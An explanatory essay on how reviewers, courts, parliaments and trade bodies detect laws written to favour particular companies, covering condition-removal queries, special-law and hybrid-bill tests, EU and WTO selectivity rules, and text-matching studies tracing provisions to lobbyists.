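A computer can do more than compare a total with a limit. It can also show which condition in a clause shuts people out. Suppose a government wants to reduce the strain that large cold stores put on the electricity grid, and a bill contains this invented clause:

> A company may deduct twice the cost of batteries for a cold store if, on 31 December 2025, the company (a) operated a cold store of at least 20,000 cubic metres, (b) drew at least one megawatt at peak times, (c) had a direct connection to the high-voltage grid and (d) had been incorporated before 1 January 1985.

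The company register has incorporation dates and parent companies. The other facts come from cold-store licences and the grid operator's records, so a reviewer first has to join the three sources. The query for this clause is then:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) AS companies,
       COUNT(DISTINCT group_id) AS corporate_groups
FROM joined_register
WHERE cold_store_m3 >= 20000
  AND peak_megawatts >= 1
  AND high_voltage = TRUE
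  AND incorporated < '1985-01-01';
```

The query returns both the number of companies and the number of corporate groups, which deals with affiliates. To test a condition, the reviewer removes it, leaves the others in place and runs the query again. In this example the results are:

| Conditions applied | Companies | Corporate groups |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 1 |
| All except (a), size of store | 61 | 47 |
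| All except (b), peak demand | 4 | 2 |
| All except (c), grid connection | 7 | 4 |
| All except (d), incorporation date | 52 | 38 |

All three qualifying companies belong to one group. Removing the size condition adds the most companies, but these are steelworks, paper mills and similar plants, which a clause about cold stores can reasonably exclude. Removing the date condition adds 49 companies, all of which run large cold stores, draw a lot of power at peak times and connect directly to the high-voltage grid. A battery in any of those stores would help the grid just as much, so the date is the condition that excludes companies without serving the stated purpose.

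The computer found the 49 companies, but a person (or a model, with some risk) had to compare them with the purpose. A sponsor might answer that older cold stores have poor insulation and need more help. The reviewer can test that by replacing the date condition with one that fits the explanation, such as "in a building completed before 1985". If 21 companies in 17 groups then qualify, the sponsor has to explain why the clause depends on the company's age instead of the building's.

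This test also works when a drafter sets the number of beneficiaries just above an official limit. Suppose moving the date to 1996 lets 11 groups qualify. The clause then has too many beneficiaries to be a limited tax benefit under the House rule, but removing the date still raises the number from 11 to 38, so the 27 excluded groups are as easy to find as before.

A drafter can fool the test by using two conditions that exclude the same companies. Suppose the drafter keeps the 1985 date and adds condition (e), which requires the company to have had a contract to store the state's emergency food reserve in January 1984. Of the 52 companies that meet the first three conditions, only the same three had such a contract. If the reviewer removes only one of these two conditions, the other still excludes the remaining 49 companies and the count stays at three, so each condition looks harmless when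 tested alone. Removing both raises the count to 52.

The reviewer therefore has to try combinations of conditions. A clause with five conditions has 32 combinations, including the full clause and the clause with every condition removed, and a clause with 20 has 1,048,576. For long clauses, the reviewer can instead remove every condition that doesn't clearly serve the purpose, see who then qualifies, and restore the conditions one at a time. Here, removing those conditions would bring in all 49 excluded companies, and restoring either the date or contract condition would exclude them all again.

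## Tests used by courts, parliaments and trade bodies

A query can show that a clause about cold stores helps three companies and shuts out 49 others, but someone still has to decide whether a law may do that. Courts, parliaments and trade bodies have been deciding such questions for well over a century. Most of them judge a law by its effect, even if its wording is general. They differ mainly in how strong a reason they require for a narrow law, and in what happens to a law that fails their test.

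### A law for one ferry

Hawaii's constitution lets the legislature exercise power over state land only by general laws. In 2004 Hawaii Superferry applied to run a ferry service between the islands. The state transport department exempted the harbour works from environmental review. On August 23, 2007, the state's supreme court ruled that the exemption was unlawful. The ferry began commercial service three days later anyway, and in October a trial judge barred it from Kahului Harbor on Maui until the state had finished the review.

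The governor then called a special session of the legislature. On November 2 she signed Act 2, which allowed any "large capacity ferry vessel company" to operate while the review went on. A ship qualified if it could carry at least 500 passengers, 200 vehicles and cargo. The Act would expire when the state accepted the environmental study or at the end of July 2009, whichever came first, so it could last no more than 21 months.

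The state argued that the Act was general because its classification was rational and it applied to every company in the class. Hawaii's supreme court disagreed, in the opinion that FindLaw's *Sierra Club v. Department of Transportation of the State of Hawaii* reproduces. It adopted a test with two steps:

1. Decide whether the class is genuine or illusory. A class is illusory if, in practice, nobody but the original target will ever belong to it. Judges must consider the "actual probability" that others will join, because a theoretical possibility isn't enough.
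2. If the class is genuine, decide whether it is reasonable.

Act 2 failed at the first step, and most of the evidence came from Superferry's own history. Superferry's ship had taken about three years to build, and the company had signed its harbour agreement 23 months before its first commercial sailing. A rival would have had 21 months to do everything, and would also have needed a ship that fitted the barges and ramps the state had designed for Superferry's ship. Almost fourteen months after the Act passed, lawyers for the state and the company couldn't name to the court any other firm that had shown an interest.

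The judges also found a clue in the Act's provision for a 13-member task force that included "the president of a large capacity ferry vessel company". The Act explained who would choose the eight members representing broader groups, but it had no procedure for choosing between ferry company presidents, presumably because the drafters expected only one.

The court took the idea of actual probability from courts in Arizona and Nebraska. Nebraska's legislature had voted $33.8 million for people who lost deposits when certain loan companies failed. For anyone else to qualify, new companies of this kind would have had to open, join a particular guarantee scheme, go bankrupt and leave their depositors with losses. If each step had a one-in-three chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be one in 81. The Nebraska court held that making challengers disprove every possibility like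 this would put "artful draftmanship over reality".

This test has a weakness: it can be harder on a temporary favour than on a permanent one, so a drafter who knows the cases will leave out the expiry date. Act 2's class was closed largely because the Act expired so soon. With no expiry date, a rival could eventually have built a ship, and the exemption would have been easier to defend. Colorado's supreme court had upheld incentives meant to attract a United Airlines maintenance base, partly because they had no time limit and another aviation business might qualify later. The court accepted that legislators may have a particular beneficiary in mind, provided that others can join the class.

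The test can also work too slowly. The Hawaii court struck down Act 2 in March 2009, after the exemption had lasted more than 16 of its possible 21 months.

### Population brackets

Many disputes over special laws concern population brackets, which limit a law to places whose population is above, below or between certain figures. Courts often uphold them because populations change and other places may later qualify. In 1885 Colorado's supreme court accepted a law that created a superior court in any town or city of 25,000 people, although only Denver was that big. A court upheld Arizona's population threshold of three million for college boards on similar grounds.

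Population brackets are more vulnerable to legal challenge when they are tied to a past census. An Arizona law allowed land to be removed from towns that had fewer than 10,000 people and were in counties of more than 1.2 million, according to the 1980 census. The law applied for only 13 months. Because the census figures were fixed, a town could not enter or leave the class as it grew, and in 1990 the state's supreme court held that the law was a special law.

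A waiting period can also close a class if the law expires before anyone new can complete it. In 1961 Colorado legislators passed a bill that let a city annex any town of less than 640 acres that it had surrounded for at least five years. Only Glendale, a town inside Denver, met the conditions, and the bill would expire in July 1962, before any other town could complete the five years. The Colorado court advised that the bill was unconstitutional. The acreage and five-year conditions would not have closed the class without the expiry date, so a reviewer has to read a bill's final clauses together with its definitions.

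A law can fail a court's test for special legislation even if it covers more than one person. When Colorado changed its death penalty procedure in 2002, one provision covered only defendants who were at a certain stage of their cases on July 12 of that year. Two defendants met that condition, and the state's supreme court held that the class was illusory because no one else could ever join it.

### Missouri relaxes its test and Kentucky reverses itself

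Missouri's courts used to presume that a law with a closed class was unconstitutional, unless the state could show a "substantial justification" for it. They stopped after the Supreme Court of Missouri decided *City of Aurora v. Spectra Communications Group, LLC* in 2019.

That case concerned fees that cities charged telephone companies and other utilities for each foot of line along public land. A state law restricted these fees but exempted any city that had adopted them before May 1, 2001. The exempt class was closed, like the one in the New Orleans pushcart ban. A trial court had ordered the telephone company CenturyLink to pay the city of Cameron $138,914 in these fees. CenturyLink argued that the exemption was a special law.

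The court upheld the exemption because those cities had adopted their fees lawfully and had come to rely on the money. It decided that a closed class, by itself, no longer counts against a law. Judges now ask only whether the line the legislature drew has a rational basis, and the challenger must show that it has none. This inquiry "does not require unearthing the legislature's subjective intent". On the same day, the Supreme Court of Missouri (2019) used the new test to reject the city of Chesterfield's challenge to another closed class.

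The Missouri judges pointed out that at least 47 other states use some version of a rational or reasonable basis test, but this grouping overstates their similarity. Colorado is on the list, for example, but its courts consider reasonableness only after they have ruled out an illusory class.

*Unconstitutional State Special Laws*, a law journal note, criticizes *City of Aurora*, arguing that the standard is now "so low that any law can survive". It proposes that judges ask whether the legislature had a rational basis for leaving out a group in a similar situation. This test would be better at finding disguised benefits, because the state would have to explain why a law left out near misses like Corrow Canning in the invented water levy.

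A recent Kentucky case shows that a law can fail even a lenient test. In 2022 the legislature moved powers from the school board to the superintendent in any "county school district in a county with a consolidated local government", meaning a merged city and county government. Only Jefferson County, which contains Louisville, had such a district. The law let its superintendent approve purchases of up to $250,000 and barred its board from meeting more than once every four weeks.

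In *Coleman v. Jefferson County Board of Education*, Bisig (2025) wrote the majority opinion striking these provisions down. Under the majority's test, the state can defend a law with any reasonable, natural and distinctive basis for its classification, "whether or not it was the actual basis". But the judges could find no reason why a merged city and county government should affect the powers of a school board, which is an agency of the state, or why the law left out an independent school district in the same county. The opinion's example of a class that would pass is high schools where at least half the students don't apply to college. A legislature could pay for an extra admissions counsellor at each of these schools, because the class matches the problem.

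The Supreme Court of Kentucky had upheld the same provisions exactly a year earlier, in *Coleman v. Bd. of Educ*. Dady explains in *Kentucky Supreme Court reverses itself* that the vote was four to three both times, and that one justice had retired in between. The earlier majority had thought that there might one day be a second merged county. The school board replied that state law made this impossible, but the new majority decided that reasonableness mattered more than whether the class was open to new members.

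Dady suspects the real reason for the law was political, since Republicans control the legislature and Louisville votes Democratic. If so, the state lost only because its lawyers had no acceptable reason to offer instead.

### The barge that stopped a bill

The UK Parliament checks bills for special treatment before they pass. A hybrid bill is a public bill that affects one private interest differently from others in the same category. People whose interests it affects can petition against it, and a select committee hears them. The threshold for investigating whether a bill is hybrid is low. According to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates, a Speaker of the House of Commons ruled in 1962 that a bill should go to the officials who decide the question, called examiners, "if it be possible for the view to be taken" that it is hybrid.

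In 1976 the Labour government was trying to nationalise much of the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. Its bill defined a shipbuilding company by two main conditions. The company must have had a yard where ships were under construction on July 31, 1974, and its yards must have completed more than a specified tonnage in the three years before that date (15,000 tons for merchant ships). A schedule to the bill listed the companies.

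Robin Maxwell-Hyslop, a Conservative MP, noticed that the list included Yarrow but not its competitor Marathon, which owned the Clydebank yard near Glasgow. On May 25 he told the House that Marathon met both conditions (Hansard, 1976). A liquidator's report showed that the yard had completed two cargo ships of 11,506 tons each in early 1972, a total of 23,012 tons. A trade association confirmed that on the crucial date the yard had been building the *Key Victoria*, a vessel of 3,885 tons. It had a barge's hull, but the bill's definition of a ship covered any vessel of more than 100 tons with an integral hull.

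The Speaker first ruled against Maxwell-Hyslop. Officials had checked the bill and found it wasn't hybrid, and their new inquiries suggested that Clydebank had been making drilling rigs at the time, not ships. But Maxwell-Hyslop had verified the facts about the *Key Victoria* only that afternoon, so the officials hadn't considered them. The Speaker agreed to look again and ruled the next day that the bill was "prima facie hybrid", according to Hansard's *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Bill (Speaker's Ruling)*.

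Officials had missed the problem because they couldn't have found it from the text alone without knowing what Clydebank was building on one day in 1974. A committee had already finished examining the bill when Maxwell-Hyslop produced his evidence. Eric Heffer, a former minister, objected that MPs customarily challenged hybridity before a bill's second reading, the first main debate. Sir David Renton answered that they could have done so if the government had made the facts known (Hansard, *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries*).

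Maxwell-Hyslop didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to favour Marathon. Heffer told the House that ministers had asked government lawyers to make sure the bill avoided hybridity, and he called the result an unfortunate error. Leaving Marathon out may still have been deliberate, since another MP referred to a promise the government had made to an American firm, but the ruling didn't depend on whether there had been such a promise.

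The check has two weaknesses, and both appeared within two days. First, the House can override it. On May 27 the government moved that any standing orders on private business "are dispensed with" for this bill (Hansard, 1976), and it won by one vote. Second, a drafter can change the definition and leave the unequal treatment in place. Robert Mellish, a Labour MP, suggested an amendment to define "a ship as a ship and a rig as a rig". If that had excluded the *Key Victoria*, Marathon would no longer have met the bill's conditions. The mismatch that Maxwell-Hyslop found would have disappeared, but Marathon would have kept its exemption.

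### No staff, no premises, no tax

European Union law generally forbids governments to give aid that favours "certain undertakings", or particular businesses, if it distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A tax break can count as aid. To decide whether one is selective, the European Commission and the EU courts usually take three steps:

1. Identify the reference system, meaning the tax rules that would normally apply.
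2. Ask whether the measure departs from those rules by treating businesses differently although they are in a comparable position, given the purpose of the system.
3. If it does, let the government try to justify the difference by the nature or general logic of the system.

In 2002 Gibraltar designed a tax reform that was hard to fit into these steps because the same rules applied to every company, with no exemptions. It would have replaced the tax on company profits with a payroll tax of £3,000 a year per employee, a tax on business premises and a small registration fee. The payroll and premises taxes combined could not exceed 15% of a company's profits.

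Suppose one company employs 20 people and makes a profit of £500,000. It would owe £60,000 in payroll tax, below its cap of £75,000. A second company that makes £5 million through Gibraltar but has no staff or premises there would pay only the registration fee. Gibraltar had thousands of offshore companies like the second.

The Commission decided that the reform was state aid, but a lower EU court overturned that decision in 2008. In November 2011 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sided with the Commission in *Commission and Spain v Government of Gibraltar*. It reasoned that EU law defines aid by its effects, whatever technique a government uses. The reform's stated purpose was to tax all companies in Gibraltar, but the court found that its combination of tax bases inevitably left offshore companies untaxed.

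The judges inferred a design from the structure of the tax, without needing a memo or a confession. The same reasoning could apply to conditions that an AI system had written, because anyone can work out which companies have no staff.

Choosing what to compare a measure with is difficult. If judges had accepted payroll and property as Gibraltar's normal tax bases, they would have found no special treatment of offshore companies. The Court of Justice has since been cautious about rejecting a country's choice of tax system. In 2021 it ruled against the Commission over Polish and Hungarian turnover taxes that charged higher rates to companies with larger sales. It left governments free to set such rates unless the design was manifestly discriminatory. A tax that falls mainly on a few very large companies can therefore pass the test, even if it helps their smaller rivals.

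### Subsidies that are specific in fact

World Trade Organization rules restrict subsidies only if they are specific to certain enterprises or industries. The WTO's subsidies agreement sets out how to decide this:

1. Read the law. If it explicitly limits the subsidy to certain enterprises, the subsidy is specific.
2. Check whether eligibility instead depends on objective, neutral criteria that apply across the economy. If everyone who meets them qualifies automatically and officials follow them strictly, the subsidy is normally not specific.
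3. If there is reason to think that the subsidy is specific in practice, look at how it works. Relevant facts include whether only a few enterprises use it, whether some use it much more than others or receive disproportionately large amounts, and how officials have used their discretion.
4. Allow for how diverse the economy is and how long the programme has existed. A new programme may have few users simply because it is new.

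The third step would catch some favours that a beneficiary count would miss, such as the clause padded with 100 minor beneficiaries, because one company gets nearly all the money. The agreement also makes official discretion part of the evidence, which would help with clauses like the one that left the choice of "space vehicle" to NASA. But investigators need records of who received what, so this step works better some years after a law passes than before the vote.

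In 2003, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute over Canadian provinces that let companies cut trees on public land. The United States argued that the provinces charged too little. Canada replied that the companies made a wide range of products, and that only certain industries wanted timber because of its nature, not because of government policy. The panel held that wood products industries were still a limited group. It also rejected the argument that a subsidy is specific to a group only if the government deliberately restricts it to that group.

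The agreement gives no figure for "a limited number" of users, so the result is harder to predict than under the House of Representatives' ten-beneficiary limit. Its examples of neutral criteria include the number of employees, so the test can miss favours that depend on size thresholds, as the 1996 Line Item Veto Act did. Only governments can bring cases, and they have no reason to complain about a favour that doesn't affect their own trade.

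Trade negotiators were disguising benefits long before the WTO existed. In the early 1900s Germany wanted to lower its duty on Swiss cattle, but it had promised many other countries that their goods would get its lowest rates. So it created a tariff line for brown or dappled mountain cattle that were raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed above 800 metres for at least a month each year. Swiss herds fitted this description. Denmark also raised cattle, but its highest point is only about 170 metres, so no Danish farmer could ever meet the conditions at home.

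### A bus to the ball game

The US Constitution contains no general ban on special laws. Someone who objects to a favour for a competitor can argue in federal court that it violates equal protection, but only if they have standing to sue. The challengers in Apache Bend lacked standing. Unless the law affects a fundamental right or uses a suspect classification such as race, judges ask only whether it is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose.

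For example, public transport systems that receive federal money generally may not run charter buses, because those buses would compete with private companies. King County Metro, which serves Seattle, had taken fans to Mariners baseball games for more than ten years when a 2008 regulation made clear that this counted as a charter service. The agency got an exception for that season but not for 2009, when no private company reached a deal with the team.

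Senator Patty Murray of Washington then added a clause to a spending law that barred federal officials from using the money to enforce the charter rules against certain transit agencies. The clause covered any agency that, during fiscal year 2008, had received 60 days to comply and then an exception. Only King County Metro met these conditions. Two trade associations of private bus companies sued, and a trial judge struck the clause down.

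Garland (2011), in *American Bus Ass'n v. Rogoff*, reversed that decision for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The opinion openly describes the clause as Senator Murray's effort to help her constituents get to games. The court found legitimate purposes in helping disabled fans, restoring affordable transport and reducing traffic. These purposes came from a press release by Murray, not from the law itself, and the court would have accepted a purpose that nobody had stated.

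The private companies objected that they could have provided the service and that fans in other cities might need the same exemption. Both points are relevant to whether the clause was a favour, but they didn't matter in court because judges who apply this test accept a poor fit between a law and its purpose.

The same court had already shown that a record of use may count for little. A defence spending law for 2000 gave an outsourcing preference to firms "under 51 percent Native American ownership". As far as anyone in the case knew, the Defense Department had used the preference that year for just one contract, at an air force base in New Mexico. Employees who said they had lost their jobs because of the contract complained that Congress had held no hearings and left no evidence of its motives. Randolph (2003), in *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States of America*,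 upheld the contract, which had gone to a firm owned by two tribal corporations, and wrote that Congress need not "articulate its reasons for enacting a statute".

One firm's successful use of the preference doesn't prove that it was the only member of the class, and other firms could have qualified. A single user would at least have been evidence under the WTO agreement, but the court considered only whether Congress could help this type of beneficiary.

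Federal courts are much stricter when a law punishes someone. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In *Foretich v. United States* (2003), the same appeals court considered a 1996 law that limited the power of courts in Washington, D.C., to order visits between a parent and child in custody disputes. The law applied only to cases that met a series of conditions, including the child's age and a long stay abroad, and these conditions matched one family. The mother, Elizabeth Morgan, had accused Eric Foretich of abusing their daughter, which he denied, and had hidden the girl from him in defiance of a court order.

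The appeals court struck the law down. In attainder cases, judges consider whether a burden resembles historical punishments, whether it serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators meant to punish. The court treated the second question as the most important and found no convincing reason for a rule that burdened one father but no one else in a similar case.

This safeguard does little against most disguised benefits. The private bus companies in Seattle lost their protection from a competitor, but a court would be very unlikely to consider that punishment. Foretich could win because the law burdened him personally, whereas all taxpayers share the cost of a typical tax favour.

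### When nobody can prove a motive

A challenger can win under nearly all of these tests without proving what the drafter intended, and proving it wouldn't always help. Colorado's court allowed legislators to have one airline in mind, and everyone knew whom Murray wanted to help. Motive matters most in the federal courts, where it can support a claim of attainder. Randolph noted that the contract case might have been different if the employees had argued that Congress had an illegitimate purpose.

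The tests can give very different results for the invented food-plant exemption, which probably fits only Eskhall Sugar. The table assumes that each test applies to a water levy.

| Test | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii's special-law test | Invalid | No firm can join after December 31, 2025 |
| Missouri's special-law test | Valid | Firms with old licences may have relied on free water |
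| UK check for hybrid bills | Uncertain | Officials must decide whether other food plants are in the same category |
| EU selectivity | Selective | Other firms use water too, and university research has no clear link to the levy |
| WTO specificity | Specific | The text limits the exemption to part of one industry |
| US federal equal protection | Valid | A judge can imagine a legitimate purpose |

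Four of these results would be the same if an AI system had written the exemption and nobody could find out why. With an inherited or model-originated benefit, a court may find nobody whose motive it could examine, but other firms still couldn't join the class and research would still be irrelevant to water use.

The two tests that would uphold the exemption are easier to exploit, because they depend on whether someone can think of an acceptable reason. Kentucky's test has the same weakness. The state lost partly because it couldn't explain its law, even at a rehearing. A language model could have suggested a dozen explanations in a minute, for example that a very large school district needs to buy things quickly. The court couldn't have rejected that explanation merely because no legislator had thought of it in 2022. It would have had to ask why having a merged city and county government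 was a good way to identify large districts, and why their boards should meet only once every four weeks.

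## Tracing a provision to whoever proposed it

Barlett and Steele showed that a clause in the 1986 tax reform benefited Bizcap, but they never found out who had asked for it. They couldn't have learned this from the wording or from a list of the companies that qualified. Evidence of who proposed a provision comes from other documents, such as lobbyists' letters and earlier drafts, or from rules that require officials to declare where a text came from.

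### Half a million possible pairs

Amy McKay, who coined the term "microlegislation", found an unusually good set of such documents. In 2009 hundreds of interest groups sent the US Senate Finance Committee written comments on the planned health reform, and senators on the committee offered 564 amendments. McKay used plagiarism-detection software and other methods to connect the comments to the amendments, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Pairing 866 groups with 564 amendments gives almost 490,000 combinations, too many to read side by side. McKay also traced campaign contributions from the groups and their lobbyists and collected information about fundraising events.

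Groups that gave money were more likely to get what they asked for. Giving raised the predicted probability that a group would get an amendment it wanted from 7% to 26%. The committee chairman's version of the bill met about 41% of the requests of groups that had given to committee members, compared with 22% for other groups. The odds that a senator would offer something a group had requested were at least three and a half times as high if the group or one of its lobbyists hosted a fundraiser for that senator.

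The link was stronger for committee amendments than for votes and floor debates, which more people follow. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) argues that contributions are more likely to work when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. This describes well how a disguised benefit gets into a bill.

These figures don't prove that money bought the amendments, because groups tend to give to senators who already agree with them. Contributors did better than groups that lobbied the same people at the same time without contributing, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study also depended on groups putting their requests in writing, because the software had no text to compare when a lobbyist asked in person.

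### Six words in a row

In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", an investigation of model bills. Interest groups write these so that legislators in many states can introduce them. The Center for Public Integrity explains how the two newspapers searched nearly a million state bills for copied text:

1. A dozen reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews.
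2. To save time, a computer compared a bill with a model only if they had a keyword in common, such as "guns".
3. It reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" and "walking" counted as the same word, and looked for runs of six or more words that appeared in both texts.
4. It gave each pair with such a run a score of up to 100. The score depended on the longest shared run and on how many shared runs had at least five words and at least ten.
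5. The reporters counted a bill as copied only if it scored 80 or more.

According to the Online Journalism Awards, the search found at least 10,000 copied bills, about 1% of those it covered. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the threshold were probably copies too, but left them out to make fewer false accusations.

A small example shows what this method catches. Suppose a lobbyist for Eskhall Sugar, the likely winner from the invented water levy, had sent the ministry this sentence:

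> No levy applies to a food plant that held a water licence dated before 1 July 1962.

The sentence has 17 words, counting numbers as words, and therefore 12 overlapping runs of six words. The first is "No levy applies to a food" and the second is "levy applies to a food plant". The table compares the sentence with three versions that might appear in a bill. Its last column shows how many of the ten invented firms have an old enough licence.

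| Text in the bill | Longest shared run | Six-word runs shared | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The levy does not apply to a food plant that held a water licence dated before 1 July 1962." | 15 words | 10 of 12 | 6 |
| "Food plants are exempt from the levy if their right to draw water dates from 30 June 1962 or earlier." | 2 words | None | 6 |
| The lobbyist's sentence with "1952" instead of "1962" | 16 words | 11 of 12 | 2 |

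The second version does exactly what the lobbyist wanted, but a text matcher would miss it. The third gets the highest score, although it is useless to Eskhall, whose licence dates from 1958. A beneficiary count would treat the first two versions alike and the third differently, because the count depends on what the conditions do.

### Amendments from Amazon and eBay

Text matching can also start with a careful reader. When the European Parliament was considering a new data protection law, the campaigner Max Schrems noticed that amendments resembled papers by lobbyists for Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law* reports that members of the parliament often couldn't remember their own amendments.

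LobbyPlag, a German website, put the lobby papers and the amendments side by side. The Daily Dot reported 64 passages with identical text. For three British MEPs, between 23% and 25% of their proposed amendments contained lobby text, according to Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*. The digital rights network EDRi reported that the parliament's consumer affairs committee adopted amendments that the companies and the chamber had written.

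Both investigations needed the original documents. The newspapers' list of 2,100 models was far from complete, because many groups don't publish theirs. In the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022), Michael Squires, who reported on the project for The Arizona Republic, says almost nobody documents when a model bill changes hands. A favour for one company is even harder to trace this way, because Eskhall's lobbyist would need to send only one private email, while a group that wants the same law in 30 states has to circulate its text widely.

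A match also doesn't show who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found shared text in school guidance from West Virginia, Utah and TeachAI. TeachAI had published a template, so the direction is fairly clear there. For other pairs of documents, the study counted shared runs of five, eight and ten words but did not report which text came first. Two bills may also match because both contain text from a third.

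### The same proposal in new words

People have always been able to avoid a text matcher by rewriting the text. In *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) pointed out that legal drafters often paraphrase and reorder text, and had people label 4,721 pairs of bill subsections to train a model that compares bills better. Rewriting a long bill used to take days, but a language model can do it in minutes and can make a different version for each of 50 legislators.

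Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, found that widely used plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin often miss machine-paraphrased text. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, tested plagiarism detectors on such text in a competition. They took pairs of scientific articles on similar subjects, had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one article, and put the results into the other. Some prompts told the model to use as few of the original words as possible.

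A program that looked for shared runs of words found only 8% of the copied text. It had found 35% on a 2012 collection of plagiarised documents, where nearly everything it flagged was copied. The best program in 2025 compared meaning instead. It used a language model to turn each paragraph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that paragraphs with similar meanings had similar lists. It found 82% of the paraphrased text, but only 58% of what it flagged was copied.

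Its false alarms would be a bigger problem in a legislature, because about seven in ten of the article pairs contained copying, whereas hardly any of McKay's 490,000 pairs of groups and amendments would. Texts on the same subject also resemble each other without any copying. Two of the weaker programs were more likely to flag paragraphs that a model had innocently reworded than paragraphs taken from the other article. Bills about water levies would cause the same confusion, since they all have to mention licences, plants and dates.

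### Matching comments to rules by meaning

Federal rulemaking is a good place to test this approach, because US agencies publish a proposed rule, the public's comments on it and the final version. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies. They used embeddings to find possible matches between comments and provisions, a small model trained for the task to score them, and a larger language model to judge the most promising ones.

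The researchers compared how often agencies used a commenter's words with how often they took up the point in their own words. For provisions that an agency had modified, 10.8% of the matched comments had wording that went directly into the rule, and the agency responded to another 11.8% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. If these labels are right, a search for copied words would miss slightly more than half of the apparent influence, even if nobody used AI to hide it.

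The labels are fairly good but far from perfect. When people checked 51 cases that the model had labelled as direct use of a comment's wording, they confirmed about 80%. Spangher and colleagues also tested their system on a 2017 case in which many of the right answers were known, because the Federal Communications Commission had cited individual comments in its replies. The system found 88% of about 1,200 links between the replies and the comments cited in them.

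Accuracy also varied between agencies. The trained model scored 0.69 on held-out pairs, where a score of 1 means finding every true match and reporting no false ones. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 at four agencies but below 0.1 at six others. Those six had 25 or fewer true matches to test on, so their scores are unreliable, and a reporter couldn't use them to judge whether to trust the system at those agencies.

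Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a similar method on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They asked a language model whether each comment addressed a particular obligation in a proposed rule, and checked 100 of its answers by hand. Agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. However, an embedding filter had already removed some pairs of comments and obligations, and nobody measured how many of those were real matches.

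A cruder part of their system used embeddings to decide whether a change between the proposed and final rule was just editorial or would make companies behave differently. It did badly, and its agreement with the human readers was only 0.137. It labelled 58 of 116 changes as editorial, while the readers labelled 15. As with "1952" in the water levy, changing one digit can determine who has to pay while barely affecting the embedding.

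Systems that shorten documents before comparing them have the same difficulty. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used short summaries to match lobbyists' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments, generating summaries for 88,853 amendments. A summary such as "exempts some food plants from the levy" would match both the Eskhall clause and a genuine exemption for small bakeries.

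Even a correct match doesn't prove influence. In Fan and Yao's data, the agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. But the difference within a single rulemaking was too uncertain to show that comments had any effect, and most of the revised obligations had no matching comment. An agency may change a sentence because its own lawyers found a mistake, and a company that had complained about the same sentence would then look influential.

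### Changes at the White House's suggestion

A disclosure rule can avoid some of this guesswork by making officials say where a change came from. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires this for changes from one source, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews important draft rules before agencies publish them. After publishing a rule, the agency must identify the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft to OIRA and say which of them OIRA suggested or recommended. The Department of Energy's *Changes recommended by OIRA (June 2012)* (2012) is one such disclosure.

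The order was still in force in 2025, when President Trump extended it to agencies that had been outside this kind of review. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) set April 21 of that year as the deadline for agencies to comply fully.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, has checked more than once whether agencies disclose these changes. *Regulatory Reform* covered four regulatory agencies in the 1990s and recommended that OIRA give agencies guidance on meeting the order's transparency requirements. By 2009, GAO found that the records generally met the requirements but sometimes left unclear who had made a change. OIRA's reviews had led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules GAO studied, and in about half of those the regulatory text changed. Agencies also disagreed about which changes were "substantive" enough to report. OIRA had carried out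 one of eight earlier recommendations for making the process more transparent.

The largest gap is the period before an agency submits a rule, when it often discusses the rule informally with OIRA. If OIRA suggests an exemption at that stage, the submitted draft already contains it, and comparing that draft with the final rule shows no change. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) recommended that disclosure cover this informal period, but the White House budget office, to which OIRA belongs, disagreed. The watchdog POGO has complained that the budget office is violating the order, and notes that the order says "review" without any qualification.

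The order also lets readers trace a change only as far as OIRA. A company might have suggested the exemption to OIRA, which then passed it on. OIRA has to keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders, so a reporter can find out that the company met with OIRA. But the log doesn't connect the meeting to a particular sentence in the rule.

### Footprints and registers

A legislative footprint is a record of which outsiders influenced a bill. Since June 2024, German federal ministries have had to explain, in the memorandum that accompanies a bill, the extent of any substantial contribution lobbyists made to its content. The rule covers lobbyists, whom Executive Order 12866 misses, but the ministry decides what counts as a substantial contribution. American agencies couldn't agree on what "substantive" meant, and a ministry might think a single date too minor to mention. The rule also doesn't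 bind members of parliament who write their own bills or amendments.

Germany's lobbying register may be more useful for tracing a clause. Since March 2024, lobbyists have had to name the bills they are trying to influence and upload their main position papers. This gives text-matching tools a supply of original documents, which LobbyPlag had to search for. In the European Parliament, the member in charge of a report has to attach a list of the lobbyists who gave input, but the list doesn't show what each of them asked for.

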